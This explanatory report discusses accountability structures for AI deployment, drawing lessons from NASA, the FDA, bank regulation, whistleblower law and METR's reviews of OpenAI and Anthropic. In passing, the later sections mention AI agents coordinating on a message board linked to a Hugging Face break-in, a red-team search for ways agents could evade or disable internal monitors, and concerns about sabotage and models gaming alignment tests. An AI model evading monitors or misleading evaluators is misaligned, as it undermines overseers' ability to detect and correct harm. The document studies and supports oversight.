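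The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a technical authority funded by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would be responsible for the technical requirements, decide on every waiver, separately verify that a shuttle was ready to launch, and determine what counted as an anomaly. Before the Challenger accident, the booster project had decided whether damage to its own seals counted as an anomaly.

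NASA set up such an authority before the shuttle flew again in 2005. The following year it moved the authority's engineers closer to the field centres where the work was done, but kept them outside the programmes' chain of command. The clearest test came at the June 2006 review of the next launch. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recommended against flying because more foam might come off the fuel tank. NASA's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and the shuttle flew safely on 4 July.

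Separation worked to the extent that two senior officials, Scolese and O'Connor, said no in a formal review and Griffin, the head of the agency, had to overrule them openly. Before Challenger, the engineers' objection never reached the top. Scolese and O'Connor did not press further because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, which reduced the possible loss. Griffin also argued that waiting would create worse schedule pressure later, since the shuttles were due to retire in 2010; he may have been right, but he was responsible for that schedule.

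The shuttle's later record says little about whether the reform made it safer. It flew 22 more missions without losing a crew. Two of the first 113 flights had ended in disaster, so even if nothing had improved, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about two in three:

(111 / 113)²² ≈ 0.68

NASA also redesigned the fuel tank and began inspecting every shuttle in orbit, and either change could have prevented an accident on its own.

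### Drug safety after Vioxx

The painkiller Vioxx is the closest of these cases to deployment monitoring, because the main warnings came when people were already using it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Vioxx in 1999. A trial the next year found four to five times as many heart attacks among patients on Vioxx as among those on an older painkiller. The manufacturer, Merck, argued that the older drug protected the heart. The FDA did not add the finding to the label until April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004 after another trial confirmed the danger, and by then about 20 million Americans had taken it.

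The FDA had a separate Office of Drug Safety that studied side effects after approval, but it could only make recommendations. The Office of New Drugs, which had approved Vioxx, also decided whether to restrict it. David Graham, a scientist in the safety office, told a Senate committee in November 2004 that this was a conflict of interest, because the approving office would have to admit that it had been wrong. Extrapolating from studies of much smaller groups, he estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States.

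The FDA's funding also favoured approval. A 1992 law required drug companies to pay fees that funded faster reviews, and until 2002 the FDA could not spend those fees on monitoring drugs after approval. The same law introduced review deadlines. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal. The estimate was very imprecise because few drugs are ever withdrawn, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 28, and FDA staff disputed the underlying data. The deadlines also may not have caused the withdrawals, since drugs that are harder to assess may take longer to review and so be approved close to the deadline.

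Senators Charles Grassley and Christopher Dodd proposed a separate centre in 2005 that would monitor drugs on the market and report directly to the head of the FDA. Opponents replied that a drug's risks must be weighed against its benefits, which the approving office knows best. They could point to Tysabri, a multiple sclerosis drug whose makers stopped selling it in February 2005 after a few patients developed a rare brain infection. Many other patients wanted it back, and the FDA let it return with restrictions in June 2006. An office responsible only for side effects would have had little reason to allow that, just as a reviewer who bears none of the consequences of delay has little reason to approve a release.

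The Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, recommended a compromise in *The Future of Drug Safety* (2006). Someone from the safety office would join the review team for each new drug, and the two offices would share authority over safety decisions after approval. In 2007, Congress strengthened the FDA's powers over drugs already on sale but did not create the separate centre, so nobody knows how well full separation would have worked.

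The compromise would suit AI companies well. The team that launched a model should have a say in whether to withdraw it, because it knows what users would lose, but it should not be able to outvote the people who found the harm.

### What reviewers and product teams lose

Reviewers who move away from a product team are less likely to hear informal remarks, such as an engineer admitting at lunch that a test looked odd. The team may also come to see them as outsiders whose objections it needs to manage.

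Whether this outweighs the gain depends on how much information the reviewers lose. Suppose reviewers inside the product team notice 80% of serious flaws but insist on a delay for only 40% of those, because their manager wants to launch, so they stop 32% of serious flaws. Separate reviewers notice only 50% but insist on a delay for 90% of those, so they stop 45%. In this example, separation stops more flaws unless the separate reviewers notice fewer than about 36% of them. A company can avoid most of this loss by letting reviewers sit with the product team while someone outside the team sets their pay and hears their objections. NASA's revised arrangement and the Institute of Medicine's proposal both took roughly this form.

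A bigger worry is that product teams will stop checking their own work. Suppose a model has ten serious flaws. The team finds seven and the reviewers catch half of the other three, so 1.5 get through on average. If the team relaxes and finds only four, the reviewers have to catch 75% of the remaining six to keep that average at 1.5.

Something like this seems to have happened in banking, where many firms had separate layers of control in the business units, the risk department and internal audit. In *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that this system had created "a wholly misplaced sense of security" and blurred responsibility. The Commission relied on testimony and case studies, so it could not measure how much less careful the business units had become. But the risk is serious enough that a company should hold the product team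 responsible for flaws that reviewers find as well as those that reach users. Google's error budget has this effect because developers lose their next launch when a release goes wrong.

### Competition between companies

Reviewers fully separate from the product team still work for the company, which doesn't bear the whole loss either. Suppose fines, compensation and lost customers would cost the company 40% of the $500 million. A reviewer who weighs these costs perfectly on the company's behalf will hold a model when the chance of a real problem exceeds 20 / (0.4 × 500), or 10%. Moving the decision from the executive to this reviewer lowers the threshold from 20% to 10%. Lowering it to 4% would require someone outside the company, such as a court or a regulator, to make the company pay for the rest of the loss.

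Competition also makes delay cost the company more than it costs society. Suppose $15 million of the $20 million comes from customers who would switch to a rival's model. The company loses that money, but the customers still get a model, so society loses only about $5 million. The right threshold is then 1%, and even a company that paid for all the harm it caused would hold back too few models.

If rivals waited too, customers would have nowhere else to go, and the delay would cost the company $5 million instead of $20 million. Even the executive who bears only a fifth of the loss would then hold the model once the chance of that loss reached 5 / (0.2 × 500), or 5%. This gives a company one reason to want a slowdown that also binds its competitors. Constantin notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for the industry to slow down and that Sam Altman has backed the plan.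 But each company would have to trust that the others were waiting, because the first to break the agreement would win the others' customers.

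## Naming one accountable owner

Even a company with independent reviewers can ignore a warning if everyone who sees it assumes somebody else is dealing with it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom and played them a recording of another student apparently having a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of the students who thought nobody else was listening went for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

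If five people each have an independent 31% chance of acting, the chance that at least one of them does is 84% (1 − 0.69⁵), about the same as for one person who believes she is alone. On these figures, the extra listeners make little difference. Companies may do worse, because colleagues can see each other's reactions and the students couldn't. An engineer who notices that the safety team has read an alert and done nothing may conclude that it is harmless, while the safety team concludes the same from the engineer's silence.

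The usual remedy is an accountable owner, the one named person who must answer for whether the company acted on a warning.

### Doing the work and answering for it

Project managers often assign the people involved in a task to four roles, known by the initials RACI. Responsible people do the work, and one accountable person answers for the result. Others are consulted before the decision or informed after it. For an alert about a chatbot's advice, reviewers and engineers might do the work and the head of deployment might answer for it. She would consult lawyers and doctors and inform customer support.

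Companies easily confuse investigating an alert with owning it. Managers may think an alert has an owner because somebody is investigating it, but the investigator may consider her job done once she has sent her report. The accountable owner remains responsible until there is a decision and engineers have carried it out.

Even with one accountable owner, on-call staff should be able to pause a run, and a committee can still veto a launch.

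### What an owner needs

An owner first needs a defined set of alerts. Each type of alert should have exactly one owner, and one person should own the alerts that fit no type. That last role is needed because some activity is hard to classify. OpenAI's staff, for example, struggled to classify the agents' message board before the Hugging Face break-in.

She also needs a deadline for a written decision, counted from when the alert arrives. She can stop the release, restrict it, let it continue, or hold it for a stated time while staff collect specific evidence. The company shouldn't widen the release in the meantime. If she misses the deadline, this limit stays in place and the alert goes to her deputy, who needs the same access and powers.

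The owner of an alert must be able to order an investigation and stop the release without asking permission. If she can't, the company has probably named the wrong person, and whoever can stop the release should own the alert instead.

The owner should record her reasons, especially when she lets a release continue. People ask for an explanation when a launch stops, but a decision to continue usually goes unrecorded. A useful record is short and covers the evidence, any disagreement, why the risk is acceptable, what finding would reverse the decision and when she will review it.

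### An alert about harmful advice

Suppose a company with 40 million daily users gives a new version of its chatbot to 5% of them, or 2 million people, on a Monday. Under the release plan, the share will rise to 25% on Thursday and 100% the following Monday unless someone intervenes.

At 9 a.m. on Tuesday, reviewers confirm that on its first day the new version told 26 users to stop a prescribed medicine or change the dose without asking a doctor. That is 13 cases per million users, up from the old version's usual 3, so the update causes about 10 extra cases per million users a day.

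In the same scenario without an accountable owner, the reviewers post their finding in a channel that four teams read. The safety team considers it a quality problem and leaves it to the product team, which expects the safety team to ask for a halt if the problem is serious. The lawyers wait for a medical assessment that nobody has ordered. The on-call engineers check the servers and find them running normally. The rollout continues on schedule until Wednesday of the following week, when a newspaper reports that a user has been hospitalized. The chief executive restores the old version by midnight.

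From the Tuesday of the alert, the new version spends two days with 2 million users, four with 10 million and three with 40 million:

(2 × 20) + (4 × 100) + (3 × 400) = 1,640 extra cases

Now suppose the head of deployment owns all alerts about harmful advice and has eight hours to decide. The alert pages her and freezes the rollout at 5%. She asks a doctor to read the 26 conversations and engineers to look for a cause. At 3 p.m. she signs this decision:

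| Entry | What the owner writes |
|---|---|
| Alert | 26 confirmed cases of unsafe advice about medicines, 13 per million users against a usual 3 |
| Decision | Return all users to the old version by 9 p.m. today |
| Reasons | A doctor judged 9 of the 26 cases dangerous, and engineers have no quick fix |
| Disagreement | The product lead wanted to stay at 5% to collect more data |
| Condition for another release | The new version does no worse than the old one on 2,000 test conversations about medicines |
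| Signed | Head of deployment, Tuesday, 3 p.m. |

The new version runs for another half a day and causes about 10 more cases instead of 1,640. Most of the improvement comes from freezing the rollout at 5%. If the owner had left it there for the full nine days, the new version would have caused 180 extra cases, almost 90% fewer than with no owner. Software could freeze a rollout without an owner, but the product team would soon ask to lift the freeze, and somebody would have to decide when to do so.

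### Named managers at British banks

The largest test of holding named individuals accountable comes from British banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. It concluded that unless a specific individual is accountable, no one is.

Since March 2016, the Senior Managers Regime has required banks to give each top decision-maker a written statement of responsibilities and to draw up a map of who is responsible for what. Managers must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business, and regulators can fine or ban those who don't. By the end of 2018, the regime also covered insurers.

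In its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, examined whether the regime had made individuals take more responsibility and made it easier to hold them to account. It surveyed its own supervisors, interviewed practitioners and sent questionnaires to 140 firms, of which 120 replied. One part of the questionnaire went to the senior manager in charge of implementing the regime, and the other went to the unit that ran the regime.

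Of those who answered, 94% of the managers and 96% of the units said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. About 94% of firms said it had at least occasionally helped them hold people to account, and about 70% of supervisors said it had helped them do so in their own work. Half the firms thought it had made the industry more risk-averse.

These answers are probably too favourable. Few firms will tell a regulator that its rules don't work, and the PRA itself advised caution for this reason. The people answering were also responsible for making the regime succeed. Reid notes in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample was less than 10% of the 1,500 firms covered. The sample size matters less, because 120 candid answers would be enough for a rough estimate.

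A separate survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, is more convincing because it asked ordinary employees. The share who believed their senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. Other reforms may have contributed, and the survey's coverage widened over those years. Neither survey measured whether banks made fewer bad decisions.

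Regulators have rarely punished anyone under the regime. By the time of its evaluation, the PRA had opened investigations into 26 individuals, some under older rules. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers and markets, listed the outcomes of 18 cases against senior managers up to the end of 2020. Fifteen ended without formal enforcement action, and the other three led to one fine or public censure, one ban and one written undertaking. According to JD Supra, a fine in January 2024 was only the third successful case against a senior manager for breaking the regime's conduct rules. In July 2025 the FCA fined Jes Staley, the former head of Barclays, £1.1 million and banned him from senior roles, partly for failing to disclose information.

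The small number of penalties could mean that managers behave well or that they have little to fear. The PRA says the regime works mainly through everyday supervision, in which its staff ask "which senior manager is on the hook" for fixing a problem. That is believable, and an AI company's board could ask the same question even without the power to fine people.

One of the three cases concerned a release decision. In April 2018, TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new IT platform that failed immediately. The failure affected every branch and many of the bank's 5.2 million customers, and TSB took until December to recover. Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, had assured the board that the main supplier was ready. The PRA found that he had not made sure TSB had enough evidence from the supplier to support that assurance, and fined him £81,620. The two regulators had already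 fined the bank £48.65 million.

Because TSB had a named owner, the regulator could establish who should have checked the supplier. But the regime didn't prevent the launch, and Abarca's assurance may even have made the board less inclined to ask questions. An AI company's board should therefore see the evidence behind an owner's signature before relying on it.

The government now plans to keep named senior managers but remove from legislation the Certification Regime, under which firms reassess many less senior staff every year. Firms had complained of thousands of assessments with no clear benefit, according to the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). In October 2026 the regulators published their own proposals, which Recamara (2026), in *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul*, describes as a cut in red tape for insurers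 and brokers. Some respondents to the government warned that too few senior roles could leave gaps or overload the people who remain. This experience suggests that an AI company would do better to name a few owners with real power than to certify every engineer each year.

### Signatures under Sarbanes-Oxley

The United States adopted a narrower rule after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to sign its financial reports personally. They certify that, as far as they know, the report contains no untrue statement and fairly presents the company's finances (Carter Ledyard & Milburn, 2020). They must also certify that the company's controls are good enough to support that belief.

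If executives only had to certify what they knew, they would have a reason to know little. The requirement about controls makes ignorance a weaker excuse. Similarly, the owner of AI alerts could certify that serious alerts reach her, after staff have sent test alerts through the system.

Having an executive certify a company's accounts doesn't guarantee a conviction if the accounts turn out to be false. Richard Scrushy, the founder of the healthcare company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Act with false certification. All five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, but a jury acquitted Scrushy in 2005.

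Formal controls can also protect the person at the top. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore studied companies that had to restate (correct) their published accounts, comparing those bound by Section 404, a related requirement to assess financial controls, with similar companies exempt from it. After the Act, the exempt companies became more likely to replace their chief executive following a restatement, while those bound by Section 404 became less likely to. Perhaps a company that can cite its formal controls has less need to reassure investors by dismissing someone. The study examined Section 404 and not the personal signature, so its warning applies more to formal controls than to named owners.

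### Owners at AI companies

AI companies' published policies contain a lot about oversight but very little about individual owners. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found accountability provisions in 10 of the 12 policies then available, all except xAI's and Nvidia's. But METR counted any plan for internal or external oversight, and a company can have several committees without making any one person accountable for an alert.

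No leading developer appears to have published the name or job title of one person who must answer for whether monitoring alerts or incidents lead to action, though some may have such a person internally. Anthropic comes closest with its Responsible Scaling Officer, but overseeing a whole safety framework is a much broader job than making sure a particular alert gets a decision. Publishing only the job title would let outsiders know whom to ask and spare the employee the harassment that publishing a name might bring.

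### Owners without power

A company could also name an owner to have someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the people who operate automated systems to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When a complex system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame even if she had little control, and the technology keeps its reputation.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off the emergency cooling pumps. But the control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was in the steam generator tank, and the operators relied on misleading readings. Plant managers had also known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and chosen not to shut down the reactor. Newspapers still blamed the accident mainly on human error.

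Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, so she deserved some of the blame. But Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while Uber faced no criminal charges.

An on-call reviewer at an AI company could easily end up in the same position. She sees one transcript out of thousands and can't stop the launch, but her name is on the log. Making her the accountable owner would be unfair and would leave the people who can stop the launch free to ignore her.

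The objection is therefore a good reason to choose the owner carefully, but not a strong reason to go without one. If there is no owner, investigators are probably more likely to blame whoever touched the system last. A company can also hold people responsible for the decisions they take out of the owner's hands. An executive who overrules her request for a halt signs the decision to continue, and whoever denies her request for more reviewers signs the refusal. The British standard of reasonable steps has a similar effect, because regulators judge what a manager did with the powers she had.

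### Fear of blame

An owner who expects punishment for every failure has good reason not to hear about problems, and her staff may oblige her. She may also stop far too many releases. Suppose she makes 100 sensible decisions to continue, each with a 2% chance of a serious problem. The chance that at least one of them goes wrong is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

A company that dismisses owners after any failure would lose 87% of its sensible owners over 100 such decisions. Those who kept their jobs would mostly be lucky or very cautious.

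Many technology companies try to avoid this with blameless incident reviews, in which nobody is punished for what they admit. Google's engineers, for instance, write up serious failures on the assumption that everyone involved meant well and acted reasonably on what they knew. They look for the conditions that made a mistake easy, such as a confusing alert or a missing check, and assign repairs.

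Aviation offers some evidence that this brings in more reports. In 2001 Denmark changed its law so that air traffic controllers could report their own mistakes confidentially and without punishment. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the aviation safety group GAIN, reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from 15 in the year before the change to between 40 and 50 in the first year after it. Controllers had probably been keeping quiet about many such cases, since flying is unlikely to have suddenly become so much worse.

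A company can hold blameless reviews and still make one person accountable for the outcome if it keeps the two processes separate. The review establishes what happened and protects everyone who gives an honest account, including the owner. Her manager separately checks whether she met the deadline, looked at the evidence and recorded her reasons. She keeps her job if she did all this and was unlucky, but loses it if she ignored three pager alerts and invented her reasons afterwards.

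The separation won't be perfect. Staff may doubt that managers will forget what they read in a review, and a court might order the company to hand over the review in a lawsuit. Some of the caution British firms reported also came from uncertainty about what they had to document, and a short standard form would reduce that uncertainty.

### Absent or mistaken owners

The last objection is that one owner is a single point of failure, since she may be asleep, on a plane or about to resign. A deputy reduces that risk. If each independently misses 10% of urgent alerts, both will miss the same alert only 1% of the time. This will happen much more often if they work the same hours or attend the same conference, so the deputy should ideally be in another time zone. British firms may cover an unexpected absence for up to 12 weeks without regulatory approval of the substitute. That is far too long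 for an AI company to leave an alert queue with someone untrained, so the deputy should practise by taking real decisions every month.

A deputy who steps in only when the owner is away does not protect against the owner's mistakes. The former chief executive of Wyelands, a British bank, was fined by its regulator in 2024. He also served as the bank's chief risk officer and chief financial officer during his time there, according to Global Trade Review's *Banks to face greater scrutiny as PRA fines ex-Wyelands chief*. Banks normally give those jobs to different people so that they can check each other. Likewise, an AI company should ensure that someone besides the owner of an alert sees it. Reviewers should be able to go to the safety committee when they think a decision is dangerous, and the committee should read a sample of the owner's decisions to continue, including some that nobody complained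 about.

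## Protection for staff who object, outside reviewers and legal duties

A reviewer who thinks the owner of an alert has made a dangerous decision can go to the safety committee. If the committee sides with the owner or never hears of the case, the remaining options are to go outside the company, to an independent evaluator, a government agency or a court. Most of these outsiders can't stop a release, but they can make a warning harder to ignore. They often learn of the warning only if an employee feels free to tell them.

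### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni the week before. The previous day, the three had published a letter addressed to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and its Safety Advisory Group, among others.

OpenAI wrote that an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that the company called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI did not publicly identify the information or the policies.

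In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni explain each of their cases separately. Korbak was the technical contact for the evaluator METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details. According to the letter, the investigation was unprecedented and OpenAI was still developing its policies for it.

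Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, which largely means keeping the models' written reasoning readable enough for people and software to check. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, kept his managers informed and worked with the knowledge of executives and board members. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

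The two accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. Korbak could have followed his colleagues' working habits and still broken a written rule. The main factual dispute is whether the rules were clear, and outsiders can't settle it without seeing them. OpenAI has good reason to limit what employees tell outsiders, since a description of how agents can avoid its monitors would help an attacker. Balesni's work involved competitors, which makes some limits easier to justify in his case than in Korbak's.

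The effect on other employees is the same whichever account is right. An engineer who has to speak to METR next month knows that METR's main contact lost his job but not why, so her safest course is to say as little as possible.

### Why evaluators need employees to talk

An outside evaluator can read a company's code and documents, but employees know which documents are out of date and which training runs nobody monitors. In an invented example, ten engineers know about a gap in the monitoring. If each has an independent 20% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator, the chance that the evaluator hears about it is:

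1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

If a colleague's dismissal cuts each engineer's chance of speaking up to 5%, the evaluator's chance of hearing about the gap drops to 40%. The real loss may be smaller, because a good evaluator can find some gaps without help, or larger, because frightened colleagues tend to go quiet at the same time.

Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations. That would help both the company and its staff. For each investigation, the company could list the evaluators, the topics employees may discuss with them and the few subjects that need a lawyer's approval. It could also promise to correct honest mistakes made during an approved investigation rather than dismiss the employees who made them.

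The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to reduce METR's access. Sam Altman had promised in September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. METR published another review of OpenAI two weeks after the letter, but the reviewers had finished that work in August, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI was still keeping the promise.

### Whistleblower law in California and Europe

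Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has protected some employees who raise safety concerns. The protection covers employees of frontier model developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against these employees for reporting a danger, or adopt a contract or policy that prevents the report. To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

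If the employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Placing this burden on the company matters because it holds most of the evidence about its motives.

The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company has to update an employee who reports a concern every month on its investigation, and pass reports to its officers and directors every quarter. The monthly updates should make staff less likely to conclude that reporting is useless. The quarterly reports let directors learn of warnings even if the chief executive doesn't mention them, though three months is a long wait when developers release a new model every seven weeks.

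The law has three important gaps. The first is its definition of catastrophic risk, which covers only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law would probably not protect a tester who thought a chatbot was flattering users into delusions, or a reviewer who wanted to warn the police about one violent user.

Many people who notice problems are also not covered employees. A network engineer who came across the agents' message board at OpenAI might have no formal responsibility for critical incidents. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, would protect her only if she had reasonable cause to believe that someone was breaking a law or regulation.

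The third gap concerns whom an employee may report to. SB 53 lists the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and colleagues with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. Independent evaluators such as METR aren't on the list, so the law might not have protected Korbak's conversations with METR even if he had been describing a catastrophic danger. A simple amendment could add evaluators that the company itself has invited in, with little risk to company secrets because those evaluators have already agreed to keep them.

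The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and former workers as well as employees, and allows them to go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. However, it covers only breaches of the law and offers little help to engineers in San Francisco.

### What METR could see at OpenAI and Anthropic

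METR reviewed both companies several times in 2026, and its access varied a great deal. To investigate the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators concentrated on the week from 7 July, so their findings explain the agents' behaviour better than the staff's response to the warnings of May and June. They said that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

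A second exercise tested the monitoring itself. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks in July and August when one person from METR and one from Redwood looked for ways agents could avoid or disable OpenAI's internal monitors. They could read the company's code, the monitors' instructions and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found several weaknesses and also tried to estimate how much of the agents' activity the system covered. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws, but the reviewers have not verified this.

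Two people found new weaknesses in three weeks, which is a strong argument for outside review and a reason to distrust the reassuring figures that companies publish about their own monitors. The full 61-page report went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff. That seems right for a document that would help an attacker, but it means the public has to rely on the reviewers' summary.

METR had much less information for its October review of Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that METR relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, and that Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic used neither right and asked only for minor changes. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk from the company's models in July had been low, mainly because the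 models' abilities were limited, but they called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on far more internal data and dealt with AI models speeding up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Five days after the review was published, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The timing suggests that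 the review may have influenced the company, though Anthropic might have made the statement anyway.

Anthropic could redact non-public information from the November review, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. From a companion assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important point.

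The evidence can also change while a review is under way. In the spring, METR (2026) reviewed one version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then received a revised version and prepared a second review. It promised to update that review if the public version changed in a way that affected its opinion. Without such a promise, a company could get a favourable review and then alter the report.

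### Inspecting a company without power over it

Since October 2026 METR has had better terms at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its own assessments. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the team has six researchers with company laptops, desks and internal tools. Anthropic has given up its veto over publication but can still redact material in narrow, agreed categories, including customer data, legally privileged documents and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

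The exception for architecture could matter more than it appears to. The dismissed OpenAI researchers worry that AI companies will adopt model designs whose reasoning people can't read, which would make monitoring much harder. If Anthropic adopted such a design, METR could object to a redaction but couldn't explain what Anthropic had redacted.

Six people can't read Anthropic's alerts. If they did nothing else and each read 24 a day, they would get through 720 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts flagged each week, or 0.7%. But they can check triage by sampling. Suppose 1% of the alerts that Anthropic's software and staff dismiss are in fact serious. A random sample of 300 dismissed alerts would contain at least one serious case with a probability of:

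1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

At the same reading rate, the six could finish such a sample in about two days, and it would expose a badly flawed triage system. But it would have only a 3% chance of including at least one example of a problem that affects one dismissed alert in 10,000.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check on the company, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a building that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

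The essay appeared a month before Anthropic published its terms, which resolve part of the criticism. Without a veto, Anthropic could no longer suppress a damning report, and throwing METR out would itself be news. The objection about authority remains, because METR can inspect and publish, but Anthropic could still release a model that METR had concluded was too dangerous. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't ask its examiners to leave, and the regulator behind them can restrict the bank's business.

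In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who took part in METR's investigation at OpenAI, argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. A good score on an alignment test may only show that the model learned to pass the test during training. This objection applies less to the questions about staffing and escalation in the earlier sections. Even without a settled science of loss of control, an evaluator can count how many serious alerts waited more than a day, or check whether a paused run restarted without a signature.

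OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release under the company's agreements with two attorneys general, but it has no known staff of its own. METR, an outside evaluator, has investigators who can read the code and question engineers, but it has no power to halt a release. A company could address both weaknesses by having outside evaluators send their full reports directly to its safety committee, including the parts unfit for publication. The committee would then know enough to use its veto, and executives would not control what it read.

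### The US government centre

A company can't get rid of a government body by ending its contract, as it can with a non-profit. But the American body, whose survey of monitoring the first section described, is small and has lost much of its independence. The Trump administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). At an assumed $300,000 per person, including equipment and office costs, that would pay for 33 people, while OpenAI alone reportedly has about 200 people working on safety.

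The centre also lacks a permanent leader. The government dismissed one director within days of hiring him in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute now runs both. The centre has stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Both could happen. Similarly, a safety team that moves under the head of product can get a bigger budget but also a manager who wants to launch.

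The centre's problems are much like those inside the companies. It has too few people for the number of models, no secure reporting line and no authority of its own to block a release. Its silence may be the worst problem, because without that authority it depends on other people hearing its advice.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The clearest legal rule on staffing and authority is in Article 26 of the AI Act. The rule covers high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. It requires the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank that uses AI to screen loan applications could not meet this duty by assigning oversight to a junior employee who is only allowed to forward complaints.

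The deployer must also monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or basic rights, it must tell the supplier and the authorities and suspend use. This duty to suspend is the closest these laws come to OpenAI's 30-minute rule, because it applies even when the deployer is not certain of harm. Article 72 separately requires the supplier to carry out post-market monitoring by collecting and analysing data on how the system performs throughout its life.

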